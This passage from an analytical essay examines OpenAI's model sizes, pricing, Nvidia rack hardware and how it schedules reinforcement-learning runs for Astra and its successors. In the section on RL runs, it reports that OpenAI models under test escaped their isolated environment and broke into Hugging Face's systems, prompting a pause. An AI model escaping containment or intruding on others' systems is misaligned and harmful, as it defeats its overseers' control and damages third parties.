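OpenAI may also be charging more for better answers. It says GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same job, and that most work costs less despite the higher price. Since both prices doubled, the model must use less than half as many tokens for that to be true. If OpenAI believes this, it has a reason to raise the price even if GPT-5.5 is no bigger.

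Speed also doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is larger than GPT-5.4. The two respond equally quickly, but AI News reports that GPT-5.5 was designed together with Nvidia's NVL72 racks, and newer racks can run a larger model at the speed of an older, smaller one. Nvidia claims that its new chips cut the cost of running such models by up to 35 times per token. A saving close to that would be much larger than the price differences in the table.

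GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of why price is an unreliable measure of a model's size. Astra costs less than a seventh as much per input token but could easily be the larger model, because OpenAI priced GPT-4.5 for older servers.

### Reinforcement learning as a run of its own

The clearest public evidence of how OpenAI now organises RL came from a security failure. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused model inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, which included many RL runs.

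According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said in August that its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that these runs were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, six days before Astra's release.

So OpenAI now plans, sizes and delays RL runs separately from the model it is about to ship. It launched Astra while a large RL run for Astra's successors was already under way. If those successors keep Astra's base, their RL share will rise with each version. For a model with GPT-5's midpoint RL share of 31%, another RL run as large as the pretraining run would raise the share to 59%, with no new pretraining and under the same family name.

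This is good evidence that RL runs are large and separate, but little evidence of how they compare with pretraining, because "largest" ranks them only among RL runs. The public heard about them because models that act through tools can escape, which isn't a danger when a model only predicts the next token of existing text. OpenAI had no comparable reason to announce the schedule of a pretraining run.

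### Which explanations fit the record

Larger and more expensive models followed the arrival of the NVL72 racks, as expected if a shortage of fast memory had kept OpenAI from using a very large model for RL. GPT-5.5 was designed around those racks. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI used to concentrate on the raw ability of the pretrained model, but over the previous 24 months had come to weigh it against the cost of running the model, both for RL and for customers. As a result, he said, "you don't necessarily go as big as you possibly could".

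Those 24 months began around the time OpenAI started training GPT-4.5, which may have been among the last models it designed under the old priorities. In the Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson suggested that difficulties in getting Nvidia's new hardware working had delayed very large models, and Brockman answered "Yes, yes". His brief agreement with a leading question doesn't show much, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

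The view that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining also gained support. Brockman's "two years' worth of research" implies that OpenAI changed its methods as well as its hardware, and the better base model he credited for the gains in December 2025 came before the larger one in April. That is roughly the order to expect if OpenAI had to repair its pretraining before scaling it up. It fits less well with Mark Chen's account that pretraining weakened because the company neglected it for two years. Both men had an interest in sounding confident about the next model.

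The timing doesn't clearly favor either explanation. The racks began arriving in quantity around late April 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out twelve months later. A failed or delayed pretraining run could explain the gap, but so could the time normally needed to install the racks, pretrain for three or four months, and then learn to do RL on a bigger model.

Because RL on a large model takes so much compute, a large base model would be expected to get modest RL at first and more later. Brockman's "beginning point" remark and the RL runs planned for later versions of Astra fit that pattern, but without figures for RL compute, only the order can be compared, not the amounts. He also told Kantrowitz that a better pretrained model makes the later steps easier, because it learns faster and makes fewer mistakes. The chess experiments showed the same relationship, which gives OpenAI a reason to keep enlarging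 its base models even when RL takes most of the chip time.

Competitive pressure alone now looks like a weak explanation. The Next Web describes OpenAI as having been in a "Code Red" over Anthropic since at least December 2025, yet the company released a new base model four months later. Rivals were at least as threatening as they had been before GPT-5, but OpenAI now had several times as many chips, enough to develop a larger model while still releasing smaller ones every few weeks.
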